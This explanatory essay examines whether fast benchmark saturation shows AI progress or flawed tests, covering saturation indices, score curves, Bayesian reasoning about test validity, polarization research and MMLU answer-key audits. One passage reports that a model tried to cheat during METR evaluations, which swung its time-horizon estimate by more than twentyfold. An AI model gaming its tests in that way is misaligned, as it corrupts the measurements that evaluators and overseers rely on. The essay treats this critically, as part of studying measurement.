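# Rapid benchmark saturation: evidence of AI progress or of weak tests

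## What a benchmark measures and when it is saturated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Developers quote benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and companies rely on them to choose which tools to buy (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). A benchmark is saturated once the best models score near the top of its range and their scores no longer distinguish them. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the yearly AI Index, reports that tests expected to stay hard for years now saturate within months.

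Some people take rapid benchmark saturation as evidence that AI ability is growing fast. Others suspect that the tests were shallow or faulty, or that the answers had leaked into the models' training data.

Five benchmarks come up often in this debate. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. GSM8K has about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems, each needing two to eight steps. GPQA has graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that involve fixing real open-source software. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a set of original problems written by expert mathematicians.

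### Items, accuracy and guessing

A benchmark consists of questions or tasks called items, and accuracy is the share of items a model gets right. Answers are easy to check on MMLU, where the model picks one of four options, and on GSM8K, where it produces a number. Coding items are more complicated to check. In Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, the model receives a codebase and a description of a bug or missing feature, and it writes a patch. The item counts as solved if the tests that failed on the original code now pass and the tests that passed before still pass. Software around the model, called a harness or scaffold, supplies the prompt, runs the tools and may allow retries, so a coding score depends on both the model and its harness.

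Multiple-choice scores have a chance floor, the score that pure guessing would earn. For four-choice questions like those that Our World in Data's *Highest MMLU score achieved by an AI model, by country of origin* (2026) describes, the floor is 25%. A rough correction is to suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest:

score = k + (1 − k) / 4

GPQA is also a four-choice test. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) records GPT-4's 38.8% as the first score by a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models at a given date. For that score, the formula gives a k of about 18%. Models rarely guess blindly, since they can often rule out an option or two, but the correction shows how little a score in the thirties means on such a test.

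To interpret a score, researchers often compare it with a human baseline, the accuracy of a group of people on the same items. The baseline depends heavily on who is tested. CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, gives GPQA baselines of about 65% for PhD-level specialists answering in their own field and 34% for experts from other fields. A model that scores 50% is well above or well below human level, depending on which group is used.

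### Why the ceiling can be lower than 100%

The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score that a fully competent solver could get. It is below 100% because benchmarks contain answer-key errors, which are items whose official answer or test is wrong, ambiguous or rejects correct solutions. If 20 items out of 500 have a wrong official answer, a solver who makes no mistakes gets 480 items marked right, or 96%. A model that scores 98% has 490 items marked right, so it must have given the wrong official answer on at least ten items. It may have made the same mistakes as the people who wrote the key, or it may have seen the key.

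The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* reported on OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that models often failed, out of the 500 in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks were flawed because their tests required particular implementation details or checked functions that the task description didn't mention.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) gives a more theoretical reason for low ceilings. It defines the ceiling of a task as I(X;Y) / H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the right output before seeing the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty the input removes. For arithmetic, or for code with a complete specification, the input removes all the uncertainty and the ratio is 1. For a coding task with a vague description, the ratio is below 1, though more context would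 close the gap. For creative writing, some of the gap would remain even then, because readers disagree about what a good answer is. The ratio is a share of information, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean 90% accuracy.

Contamination, the presence of test items or their solutions in a model's training data, pushes scores the other way. A contaminated score alone doesn't show whether the model solved the problem or remembered the answer. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had memorised some of the official SWE-bench fixes.

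### Dates and scores

The table below gives top scores for the five benchmarks. Those for MMLU come from There's AI For That's *MMLU* and those for GSM8K from CodeSOTA and AnotherWrapper (2026). All three sites gather results that others produced, often the developers themselves and under varying conditions, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. The FrontierMath scores are those that QbitAI (2026), a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

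| Benchmark | Released | Top scores | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | September 2020 | 90.0% (Gemini Ultra, December 2023); 90.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024); 90.2% (GPT-4.1, April 2025) | 39 months to reach 90% |
| GSM8K | 2021 | 99.7% (ERNIE 5.0, April 2026 listing); 99.6% (MiMo-V2.5-Pro, October 2026 listing) | Under five years to the April 2026 listing |
| GPQA | November 2023 | 38.8% (GPT-4, at release); 91.9% (Gemini 3 Pro, April 2026 listing) | 29 months |
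| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | Above 70% when SWE-Bench Pro appeared | 18 months from release until OpenAI retired it |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | About 5% (best at launch); 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | 14 months |

The two scores in the FrontierMath row come from slightly different tests. Our World in Data describes the benchmark as 350 problems, with 50 of them in Tier 4, but Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, corrected the set in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. In the MMLU row, the best scores stayed near 90% from the end of 2023 to the spring of 2025. The scores alone can't show whether the remaining roughly 10% reflects weak models or bad questions.

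### Saturation, stagnation and human level

Writers have used "saturation" loosely. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli, of the AI Index steering committee, applied it to benchmarks on which progress had nearly stopped. Her example was ImageNet, an image-recognition test, where the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022. She also cited a visual question-answering test where the top model had scored 84.3% and the human baseline was about 80%.

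Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the benchmark's ceiling. If the scores are alike but not close to the ceiling, they call the benchmark stagnated, and a new kind of model may still score differently from the rest. A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human level, because they can all outperform people and still differ clearly from one another.

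MATH 500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, is a clear case of saturation. *MATH 500* (2026), from the model-evaluation company Vals AI, shows three models at 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, or 482, 481 and 480 correct answers. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new releases. The leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used for the same benchmark has higher scores throughout. Grok 4 scores 99.0% there and 96.2% at Vals AI, a difference of 14 items, while first and second place at Vals AI differ by one item.

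To measure how tightly the leaders cluster, Akhtar and colleagues start from sampling noise. A model that scores s on n items would score somewhat differently on another n items of the same kind, and the typical size of that wobble, the standard error, is √(s(1 − s)/n). They make one change, replacing n with a smaller "effective" number of items. Their index then takes four steps, where s₁ is the best score and s₅ the fifth best:

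n_eff = n^0.5

SE of the gap = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE of the gap

index = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between first and fifth place, measured in units of noise. The index is 1 when there is no gap, 0.37 when R = 1, and about 0.02 when R = 2. The paper calls saturation very high when the index is at least 0.9, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below that. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks in the study had high or very high saturation.

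In an invented leaderboard with 500 items, the best score is 80.9% and the fifth-best is 77.0%. If the effective number of items is √500, or about 22, the standard error of the 3.9-point gap is 12.2 points. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is then 0.32, and the index is 0.90, which means very high saturation. For the same models and the same test, counting all 500 items shrinks the standard error to 2.6 points, which raises R to 1.51 and lowers the index to 0.10, or low saturation.

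The paper uses the square root because its benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the raw n the largest ones would have almost no noise and would hardly ever count as saturated. The choice leaves the ranking of benchmarks mostly intact, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. But only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category when n_eff goes from n^0.5 to n. The index therefore seems safer for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for deciding whether a given benchmark is saturated.

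Even the category names can mislead. By the usual 95% standard, two scores are indistinguishable if R is below 1.96, and at that value the index is about 0.02. In the example with all 500 items, the index of 0.10 reads as "low saturation", yet first and fifth place still fail to differ significantly. (The formula also handles the two scores as though the models had sat separate tests. Since they answer the same items, the true noise in the gap is usually smaller.)

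The index also leaves out the second half of the definition, how close the leading models are to the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the best model always appears to have reached it. LiveBench, a test whose makers update it regularly to avoid contamination, has an index of 0.99, although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues attribute this to stagnation, but they concede that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart because reliable estimates of noise and ceilings are rare.

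Scores can still rise when the index is high. In the paper's snapshot of GPQA, the top five models score between 82.9% and 87.7%. The formulas give an index of 0.88 with the 198 questions in the version that leaderboards use. The best score in the table above is four points higher than the best in that snapshot.

### Why scores follow an S-shaped curve

Suppose that the ability of the best models grows by the same amount every year. Their scores will still rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A standard formula from educational testing shows why. It gives the probability P that a test-taker answers an item correctly:

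P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7, but when P is already high, this raises it only slightly. The middle column below shows the expected score when every item has difficulty 0. The right-hand column shows the expected score when half the items are easy (difficulty −3) and half are hard (difficulty +3).

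| Ability | All items equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 37% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +2 | 88% | 63% |
| +4 | 98% | 87% |

On the first test, raising ability from −2 to +2 takes the score from 12% to 88%, but a further rise of 2 adds only 10 points. The score rises quickly and then levels off, although ability grows at the same rate throughout. A steep or flat stretch of the curve is therefore not, by itself, evidence that progress has sped up or slowed down. On the second test, the same growth raises the score much more gradually, and the last step adds more points than either of the earlier ones. How fast a benchmark saturates depends partly on how widely its items vary in difficulty, which its makers decided before any model was tested.

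Under the formula, equal gains in percentage points can also require different gains in ability. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models gained 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark built to be hard for AI. If all items were equally hard, a 30-point gain from 35% to 65% would take 1.2 units of ability, and one from 65% to 95% would take 2.3.

Guessing raises scores, most of all at the low end of the curve. If models guess blindly among four options when they don't know the answer, the 12% in the table becomes 34% and the 88% becomes 91%. If some items have wrong answer keys, the curve levels off below 100%. This can look like a limit on the models' ability even when they answer every valid item correctly.

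Separating growth in ability from the shape of the curve requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the models' own scores. Epoch AI built one for competition mathematics by combining two sets of human difficulty ratings. In its data, which include GPT-5 (August 2025), publicly available models solved more than 95% of problems rated 5 or below, which puts them on the flat part of the curve for those problems. They were still climbing on problems rated 6 to 7, where GPT-5 solved more than 67%.

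## Two readings of the same scores, and what each predicts

Rapid saturation can be read as a sign that ability is growing fast (the progress reading) or that the test was poor or easy to optimise for (the weakness reading).

The progress reading is mainly a claim about models and the weakness reading mainly a claim about a test, so both can be partly right. Models' ability may grow fast while a particular test remains a poor measure of it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures.

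### The case for real progress

Akhtar and colleagues treat saturation mostly as a problem, but they add in a footnote that if a benchmark was valid, its saturation means models have effectively solved the task. Anyone who reads saturation as progress therefore needs reasons to think the tests were at least roughly valid.

One reason is that saturation kept happening as the tests got harder. The benchmarks that models have saturated range from school arithmetic to FrontierMath Tier 4. Leaked answers could explain some of these gains. But in Epoch AI's data on competition mathematics, models do worse as the human difficulty ratings rise. Growing skill would produce that pattern, whereas a model that relied on memory should do well on whatever it had seen. (Easy problems may also have more copies online, so the pattern isn't conclusive.)

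Another reason is that when a model improves on one benchmark, it tends to improve on others that test the same type of reasoning. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, found this pattern in the results that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published for their own models on 52 benchmarks. Leaked answers to one test wouldn't cause this, though leaks of many tests might.

Image recognition also provides historical evidence, which the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Researchers competed for years on two public image tests, ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10. The models that ranked highest on CIFAR-10 largely ranked highest on ImageNet too, and ImageNet rankings carried over to many other datasets. The rankings held up this well despite years of repeated testing on the same data, which statistics textbooks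 advise against because it should make a test unreliable. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same.

The models' ranking carried over between datasets, but their accuracy didn't, even when the datasets were similar. This suggests that a newer model with a higher score is usually better, but not that a model scoring 90% has mastered 90% of a subject. For ImageNot, researchers also retrained the model designs from scratch, so leaked answers couldn't have affected the result, but a language model's training data may include the test answers.

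### The case for weak tests

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, made the conceptual case before models had saturated any of the five benchmarks. They compare benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 Sesame Street storybook, which supposedly shows everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are an arbitrary selection (one holds only carrots), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They argue that a finite set of items likewise can't represent something as open-ended as "language understanding". They object to the general claims that people base on the scores, but don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

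OpenAI gave the weak-test reading some support in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had curated itself. *The Automated Understudy*, a critical essay on benchmarks from Notes from the Circus, quotes the company's conclusion that gains on the test "no longer reflect meaningful improvements in models' real-world software development abilities". OpenAI said the gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Developers rarely have reason to criticize a test their own models do well on, so OpenAI's statement carries more weight than the same statement from an outside critic. Still, a company may also be glad to drop a test that no longer sets its newest model apart.

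Scores can rise faster than ability even if no test items leak into the training data. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" in machine learning that a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the best score on a relevant benchmark. This gives developers good reason to train on tasks that closely resemble the test. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) observes that raising scores is expensive, but that it is much clearer how to do so than how to create meaningful benchmarks for the most advanced models.

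Models that can run software sometimes exploit the test itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes half the time. According to Notes from the Circus, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 depended on how it treated runs in which the model tried to cheat:

- about 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures
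- about 71 hours if METR left them out
- more than 270 hours if they counted as successes

METR considered none of these figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from the scoring rule.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schonberger and Marco (2026) extend the criticism to public policy. They argue that AI oversight relies on benchmarks that don't capture how models "perform for the test", and that a better system "would govern through inquiry".

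The weakness reading is easier to defend as a claim about scores than as a claim about what models can never do. In argmin's *Benchmarking Culture*, the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht criticises papers that conclude that some output isn't predictable from some input. He says that someone eventually changes the rules slightly and predicts it. The claim that models can't do research mathematics could be refuted in the same way. It is much less risky to claim only that a particular score doesn't show that they can, and an audit or a leak check can support that claim.

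### Repairable tests and mixed causes

Hardt agrees with nearly all of the critics' complaints. After listing gaming, overfitting and poor transfer to real work, he writes, "All of this is true." He also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", because they broke the rules of statistics and still drove the field forward. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), published in October alongside his new book, sums up his view of benchmarks as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

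In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt names three problems that are new with language models. Outsiders don't know what data a developer trained its model on, so a worse model may outscore a better one because it was trained more heavily for the test. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are unstable, and adding weak models can change the order at the top. As models overtake the people who grade them, researchers are running out of ways to check answers. Using other models as graders is only a limited help, because they favour their own output.

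To address cramming, he proposes that evaluators briefly train every model on the same task-specific data before the test, so that all are equally prepared. This would make comparisons fairer, but evaluators would need permission to train each model, and the results wouldn't show how a model performs without the extra preparation. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of validity in language-model benchmarks, recommends repairs at the design stage, including defining the ability in question, measuring only that ability, preparing for contamination and analysing errors.

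Deveci and Ataman attribute saturation both to better models and to training data that likely includes many test datasets, and they say it is "generally unknown" which cause matters more. They also note that scores usually drop when a harder benchmark replaces a saturated one, and that this may be because the new test is harder or because contamination inflated scores on the old one.

They nevertheless lean towards the explanation that the tests are weak, suggesting that apparent reasoning ability depends more on outside factors than on mastery of reasoning. The drop in scores can't establish that, because scores would fall on a harder test even if the earlier gains were completely real.

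### Why the curve alone decides little

Two reasonable people can look at the same saturated benchmark and end up disagreeing more than before, as this example with invented numbers shows. Maya and Tom both give a probability of 0.5 that a certain test is valid. Maya gives a probability of 0.8 that AI ability is growing fast, and Tom gives 0.2. They agree on the probabilities in the second column of the table, which show how likely the test is to saturate quickly in each of four situations.

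A valid test is very likely to saturate if ability is growing fast (0.9) and very unlikely to if ability is growing slowly (0.05). An invalid test is likely to saturate in either case, through leaks or tuning. For an invalid test, saturation is somewhat less likely under fast growth (0.6) than under slow growth (0.8), on the debatable assumption that developers whose models are really improving have less need to tune for a weak test.

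After the test saturates, Bayes' rule gives their new beliefs. It multiplies the prior probability of each situation by the probability of saturation in that situation, then rescales the products to add up to 1. For Maya, the product for "fast growth, valid test" is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The four products add up to 0.685, so the new probability of that situation is 0.36 / 0.685, or 52.6%.

| Situation | Chance of rapid saturation | Maya before | Maya after | Tom before | Tom after |
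|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, valid test | 0.90 | 40% | 52.6% | 10% | 18.4% |
| Fast growth, invalid test | 0.60 | 40% | 35.0% | 10% | 12.2% |
| Slow growth, valid test | 0.05 | 10% | 0.7% | 40% | 4.1% |
| Slow growth, invalid test | 0.80 | 10% | 11.7% | 40% | 65.3% |

Maya's trust in the test, the sum of the two "valid" rows, rises from 0.50 to 0.53, while Tom's falls from 0.50 to 0.22. But both now think fast growth is more likely. Maya's probability for it rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and Tom's from 0.20 to 0.31.

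Rapid saturation makes Tom trust the test less because he expected slow growth. He would have given saturation a 22% chance if the test were valid and a 76% chance if it were invalid. Maya would have given it 73% and 64%, so for her saturation is weak evidence that the test is valid. With these numbers, rapid saturation increases trust in the test for anyone who initially put the probability of fast growth above about 71%, and reduces it for anyone who put it lower.

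Maya's small rise depends on the debatable 0.6. If an invalid test were as likely to saturate under fast growth as under slow growth (0.8 in both cases), her trust would fall to 0.48. Tom's would stay at 0.22, so they would still disagree widely.

A fresh matched test, with new items that follow the old specification and that no model can have seen, gives Maya and Tom better evidence. Suppose scores hold up on it with probability 0.85 if the old test was valid and 0.2 if it wasn't, however fast ability is growing. If scores hold up, both multiply their odds that the old test was valid by 0.85 / 0.2 = 4.25. Maya's probability that it was valid rises to 0.83 and Tom's to 0.55. Tom's probability of fast growth, which began at 0.20, also rises, to 0.52.

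If scores drop on the new items instead, Maya's trust in the old test falls to 0.18 and Tom's to 0.05. Their beliefs in fast growth return to 0.79 and 0.19, almost exactly where they were before the test saturated. The drop removes nearly all the support that the high scores gave to fast growth, but it doesn't show that ability is growing slowly.

### How people judge unwelcome evidence

Maya and Tom apply the rules of probability without error, but real people often judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reports the best-known experiment on this. The researchers selected 48 undergraduates, half firm supporters of capital punishment and half firm opponents. Every student read about two studies that the researchers had made up. One found that the death penalty deters murder, and the other found that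 it doesn't.

Guess and Coppock (2020) describe Lord and colleagues' procedure in detail in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*. One made-up study compared murder rates over time, and the other compared neighbouring states. Lord and colleagues varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side's study always had the better method. Students first read a study's result, then its methods and criticisms of them. They rated how well researchers had conducted the study and how convincing it was, and reported how far their own views had moved, all on scales from −8 to 8.

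Both groups thought the study that agreed with them was better, a pattern called biased assimilation. Supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than that of the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. By the end, supporters said they had become more favourable to capital punishment and opponents said they had become less so, although everyone had read the same mixed evidence. This divergence is called attitude polarization.

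The students split mostly after reading the details. When they had seen only a study's result, both groups moved toward that result. After reading the methods and the criticisms, opponents reported moving further against capital punishment, even when the study supported deterrence.

Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure in 2014 with 118 people recruited online and got a very similar pattern:

| Measure | 1979, supporters | 1979, opponents | 2014, supporters | 2014, opponents |
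|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality rating, pro-deterrence study minus the other | +3.1 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −2.8 |
| Convincingness rating, pro-deterrence study minus the other | +3.2 | −2.2 | +4.1 | −2.2 |
| Self-reported change in view of capital punishment | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

They still reject the original conclusion about polarization, for two reasons. All the students in 1979 read the same mixed evidence, so there was no control group to show what a different mix would have done. The students also judged for themselves how far their views had moved. According to Guess and Coppock, replications that compared attitudes measured before and after found no polarization.

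Other follow-up work had similar findings. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation in four studies, and polarization in people's reported attitude change about capital punishment. In *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, Kuhn and Lao (1996) concluded that polarization occurs but is infrequent. They distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who started neutral and merely formed a view.

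To supply the missing control group, Guess and Coppock randomly varied how much evidence people saw for and against capital punishment. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* gives the corrected estimates, based on 686 participants. Each additional dose of evidence against capital punishment lowered supporters' approval by about 0.33 points on a seven-point scale. It lowered opponents' approval by an estimated 0.04 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Evidence in favour had no detectable effect on either group's approval. In two further experiments, on gun control and the minimum wage, Guess and Coppock again found no sign that people generally move away from the position the evidence supports, though they note that some individuals might.

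The claim that people rate evidence in a biased way is therefore well supported, but reading that evidence doesn't often seem to push their views further apart. For the benchmark debate, this suggests that people will disagree about which audits are good, but that good audits can still change their minds.

### When disagreement is reasonable

Maya and Tom's beliefs about the test moved in opposite directions, though neither made a mistake. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when this can happen to people who agree on how the evidence is produced and differ only in their starting beliefs. Their beliefs must move in the same direction if the evidence depends only on the hypothesis. They can move in opposite directions if another factor also affects the evidence and people disagree about it. For Maya and Tom, the hypothesis is that the test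 is valid, and the other factor is how fast ability is growing.

The same idea gives a possible defence of the students in 1979. Suppose a supporter of capital punishment believes that most experts disagree with her and that researchers tend to find what they expect to find. She can dismiss the unfavourable study as a product of bias and take the favourable one seriously. With Jern and colleagues' numbers, her belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88 after reading both studies, while an opponent with mirror-image beliefs falls from 0.20 to 0.12. The paper doesn't claim that the students reasoned this way, only that the data are consistent with it.

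An experiment with 417 online participants gave the theory partial support. They saw how common four diseases were, then saw two contradictory test results. Consistent reasoning should have made them more certain of their first diagnosis in some cases and less certain in others. In the cases where they should have become more certain, 43% did when the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, compared with 22% in a control group. Without that question, the most common response in those cases was to become less certain.

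Part of the benchmark dispute may well be of this kind. Someone who doubts that ability is growing fast, and knows only that a benchmark saturated in two years, can reasonably suspect the benchmark. They can also reasonably look harder at a surprising result. Lord and colleagues accepted that students could reasonably rate the unwelcome study as weaker. Their complaint, which Jern and colleagues quote, was that students then used the evidence they had discounted to strengthen the belief that had led them to discount it.

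In the benchmark debate, someone would make this mistake by arguing that the test must be weak because ability is growing slowly, and then using the test's weakness as evidence of slow growth. Tom doesn't do this. He trusts the test less than before, but he still becomes more confident that ability is growing fast.

A rule discussed in Dorst's *Rational Polarization* can catch this mistake. Under the standard assumptions of probability theory, your present belief must equal the average of your possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, so it can't drift predictably. Dorst thinks such drift can sometimes be rational, but only if one gives up some of those assumptions. Tom gave rapid saturation a 49% chance, and it lowered his trust in the test to 0.22. If the test had not saturated rapidly, his trust would have had to rise to 0.76, and Maya's to fall to 0.43. A critic who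 would have called the test weak either way isn't reasoning like Tom, nor is an enthusiast who would have trusted it either way.

Demanding audits only of unwelcome results also suggests bias. In two experiments, Edwards and Smith (1996, *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*) found that people spend longer scrutinising arguments against their beliefs and try harder to refute them. A sceptic of AI progress, for example, might insist on a contamination check for every high score but accept a low score without asking how it was obtained.

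Low scores can be wrong too. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI analysis of the open model GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond, the version of GPQA that leaderboards use. The model scored about 80% on some companies' servers and below 40% on others. Epoch AI attributed the differences to faults such as cut-off answers and wrong settings.

Enthusiasts can also audit selectively. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that models often failed, which is a sensible place to look for tests that reject correct solutions. But an audit limited to those tasks can't find tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions. It also can't give the error rate for the whole benchmark, which would require a random sample.

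The other habit is to redefine the target once the score is known. Raji and colleagues stated their objection before models did well on these tests, so this criticism doesn't apply to them. It would apply to a critic who treated a benchmark as a serious test of reasoning while models were failing it, then called it a test of memory once they passed. Developers do something similar when they choose which tests to report. Deveci and Ataman found that companies often stop using a benchmark after scoring well on it. They may have an innocent reason, since a saturated test gives them little information, but a later audit may then have no current scores to check.

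### What each reading predicts

Both readings predict that scores will drop when a harder test replaces an old one, so the drop is weak evidence for either. It is more useful to check how quickly scores recover and whether they recover on unpublished items.

Scores on a fresh matched test can also change for reasons unrelated to either reading. Hardt points out that model rankings carry over between datasets while accuracies don't. If every model loses a few points and the order stays the same, the new items may just be a little harder. Larger losses for models that had more exposure to the old items are a better sign of contamination.

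There is little evidence on private test sets, which developers can't train on because the items are unpublished. Akhtar and colleagues found that keeping a test set private had little effect on saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks in their study were private.

| Check | If the progress reading is right | If the weakness reading is right | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh matched test | Scores hold up | Scores fall, most for models that saw the old items | The new items may be slightly harder |
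| Answer-key audit | Few errors, and top models' remaining misses fall mostly on faulty items | Many errors, or scores above the ceiling because models match wrong answers | Tests that reject correct solutions make models look worse than they are |
| Memorisation probe | Models can't reproduce items or solutions, or they do equally well on items they can't reproduce | Models reproduce items and do better on those than on others | A model may remember an item that it could also have solved |
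| Private test set | Scores match those on comparable public items | Scores trail those on comparable public items | Items can leak, and private tests may differ in difficulty |
| Harder successor test | Scores drop, then rise quickly, including on unpublished items | Scores drop, then rise mainly on items that developers could have seen or tuned for | The successor may have faulty items of its own |
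| Outcomes outside the test | People who use higher-scoring models get more or better work done | Scores rise but results at work barely change | Results also depend on how people use the model and on work it can't do |

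## MMLU: a broad exam with errors in its answer key

MMLU is the oldest of the five benchmarks, and its breadth made it the standard general exam for language models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it after models had passed human performance on GLUE, an earlier language benchmark, within a year of GLUE's release.

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. About 14,000 of the questions form the test, and the rest are used as examples in the prompt or for tuning.

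Hendrycks and colleagues designed MMLU to measure what a model had learned from reading huge amounts of text, so recalling a fact counts as success. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that many MMLU items, in subjects such as philosophy and management, require only recalling a definition or fact. This weakens MMLU scores as evidence of reasoning, but it matters much less when MMLU is used to test knowledge.

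### The climb and the plateau

Crowd workers with no special training scored 34.5% on MMLU. The expert figure of 89.8% is a much rougher estimate, because no group of experts took the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of human test-takers at the 95th percentile on the original exams (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) and made an educated guess where they had no such data.

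In 2020, three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored between 25% and 26%, about the score expected from blind guessing. The largest version scored 43.9% overall, with 69% on US foreign policy but only 26% on college chemistry. Under the guessing formula from the first section, 43.9% corresponds to knowing about 25% of the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues were unsure whether larger models of the same kind would solve the test.

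GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, or about 82% after the same correction. Progress then nearly stopped. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma et al., 2024) reported that most frontier models of early and mid 2024 scored between 86% and 87%. Some developers had claimed about 90% by then, but the gap between 86% and 90% may come from the prompt. The paper also found that rewording the prompt typically moves a model's MMLU score by 4 to 5 points, and sometimes by as much as 11.

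### How an answer-key audit works

In an answer-key audit, reviewers check a random sample of questions against outside sources and use the share of faulty ones to estimate the benchmark's error rate. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Ong Jun Leang and colleagues (2024) drew 100 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, and 14 experts checked all 5,700. The checked set is called MMLU-Redux.

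For each question, the expert judged whether the question and its options were clear, then how many options were correct, and then whether the correct option matched the answer key. Where possible, the experts found the question's original source and compared its answer with the key, but they could overrule the source if they thought it was wrong.

The faults varied. For one virology question, the answer marked correct is to send the American army to West Africa to prevent Ebola outbreaks. An econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. Some multi-line college chemistry questions were split incorrectly, so part of the question became option A and the real option D was lost.

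Virology was the worst subject, with 57 faulty questions out of 100, 33 of which had the wrong official answer. Logical fallacies had 26 faulty questions, college chemistry 25 and professional law 18. The experts found no faults in nine subjects.

Gema and colleagues weighted each subject by its number of questions, which gave an overall error rate of 6.49%, compared with 5.9% unweighted. Professional law contributes the most estimated faulty items, about 30%, because it has 1,534 questions. Virology has only 166 questions but contributes about 10%. Random sampling alone makes the overall rate uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction.

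The experts' judgement adds more uncertainty. Three of them independently checked five of the worst subjects, and Gema and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Their kappa on whether a question was faulty at all was 1.0 for formal logic and 0.95 for college chemistry, but only 0.67 for virology. Another team might therefore find an error rate for virology noticeably different from 57%.

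### Scores on the cleaned items

Ten leading models scored between 55% and 60% on all 100 virology questions, but between 86% and 93% on the 43 questions without faults. Most of their apparent mistakes were due to errors in the answer key rather than gaps in their knowledge of virology.

Gema and colleagues also stress changes in rank. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, rose from 16th place in virology to joint first. This rise is less dramatic than it sounds because the second ranking includes only ten models and, with 43 questions, a single question separates first place (93%) from fifth (91%).

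In professional law and formal logic, some models did as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, or better. Gema and colleagues suggest that this may be a sign of memorisation, since a model shouldn't be able to match a wrong key by reasoning. But 11 of the 18 faulty law questions and 9 of the 13 faulty logic questions had more than one correct option. A competent model would often pick the official answer to such a question without having seen the question before.

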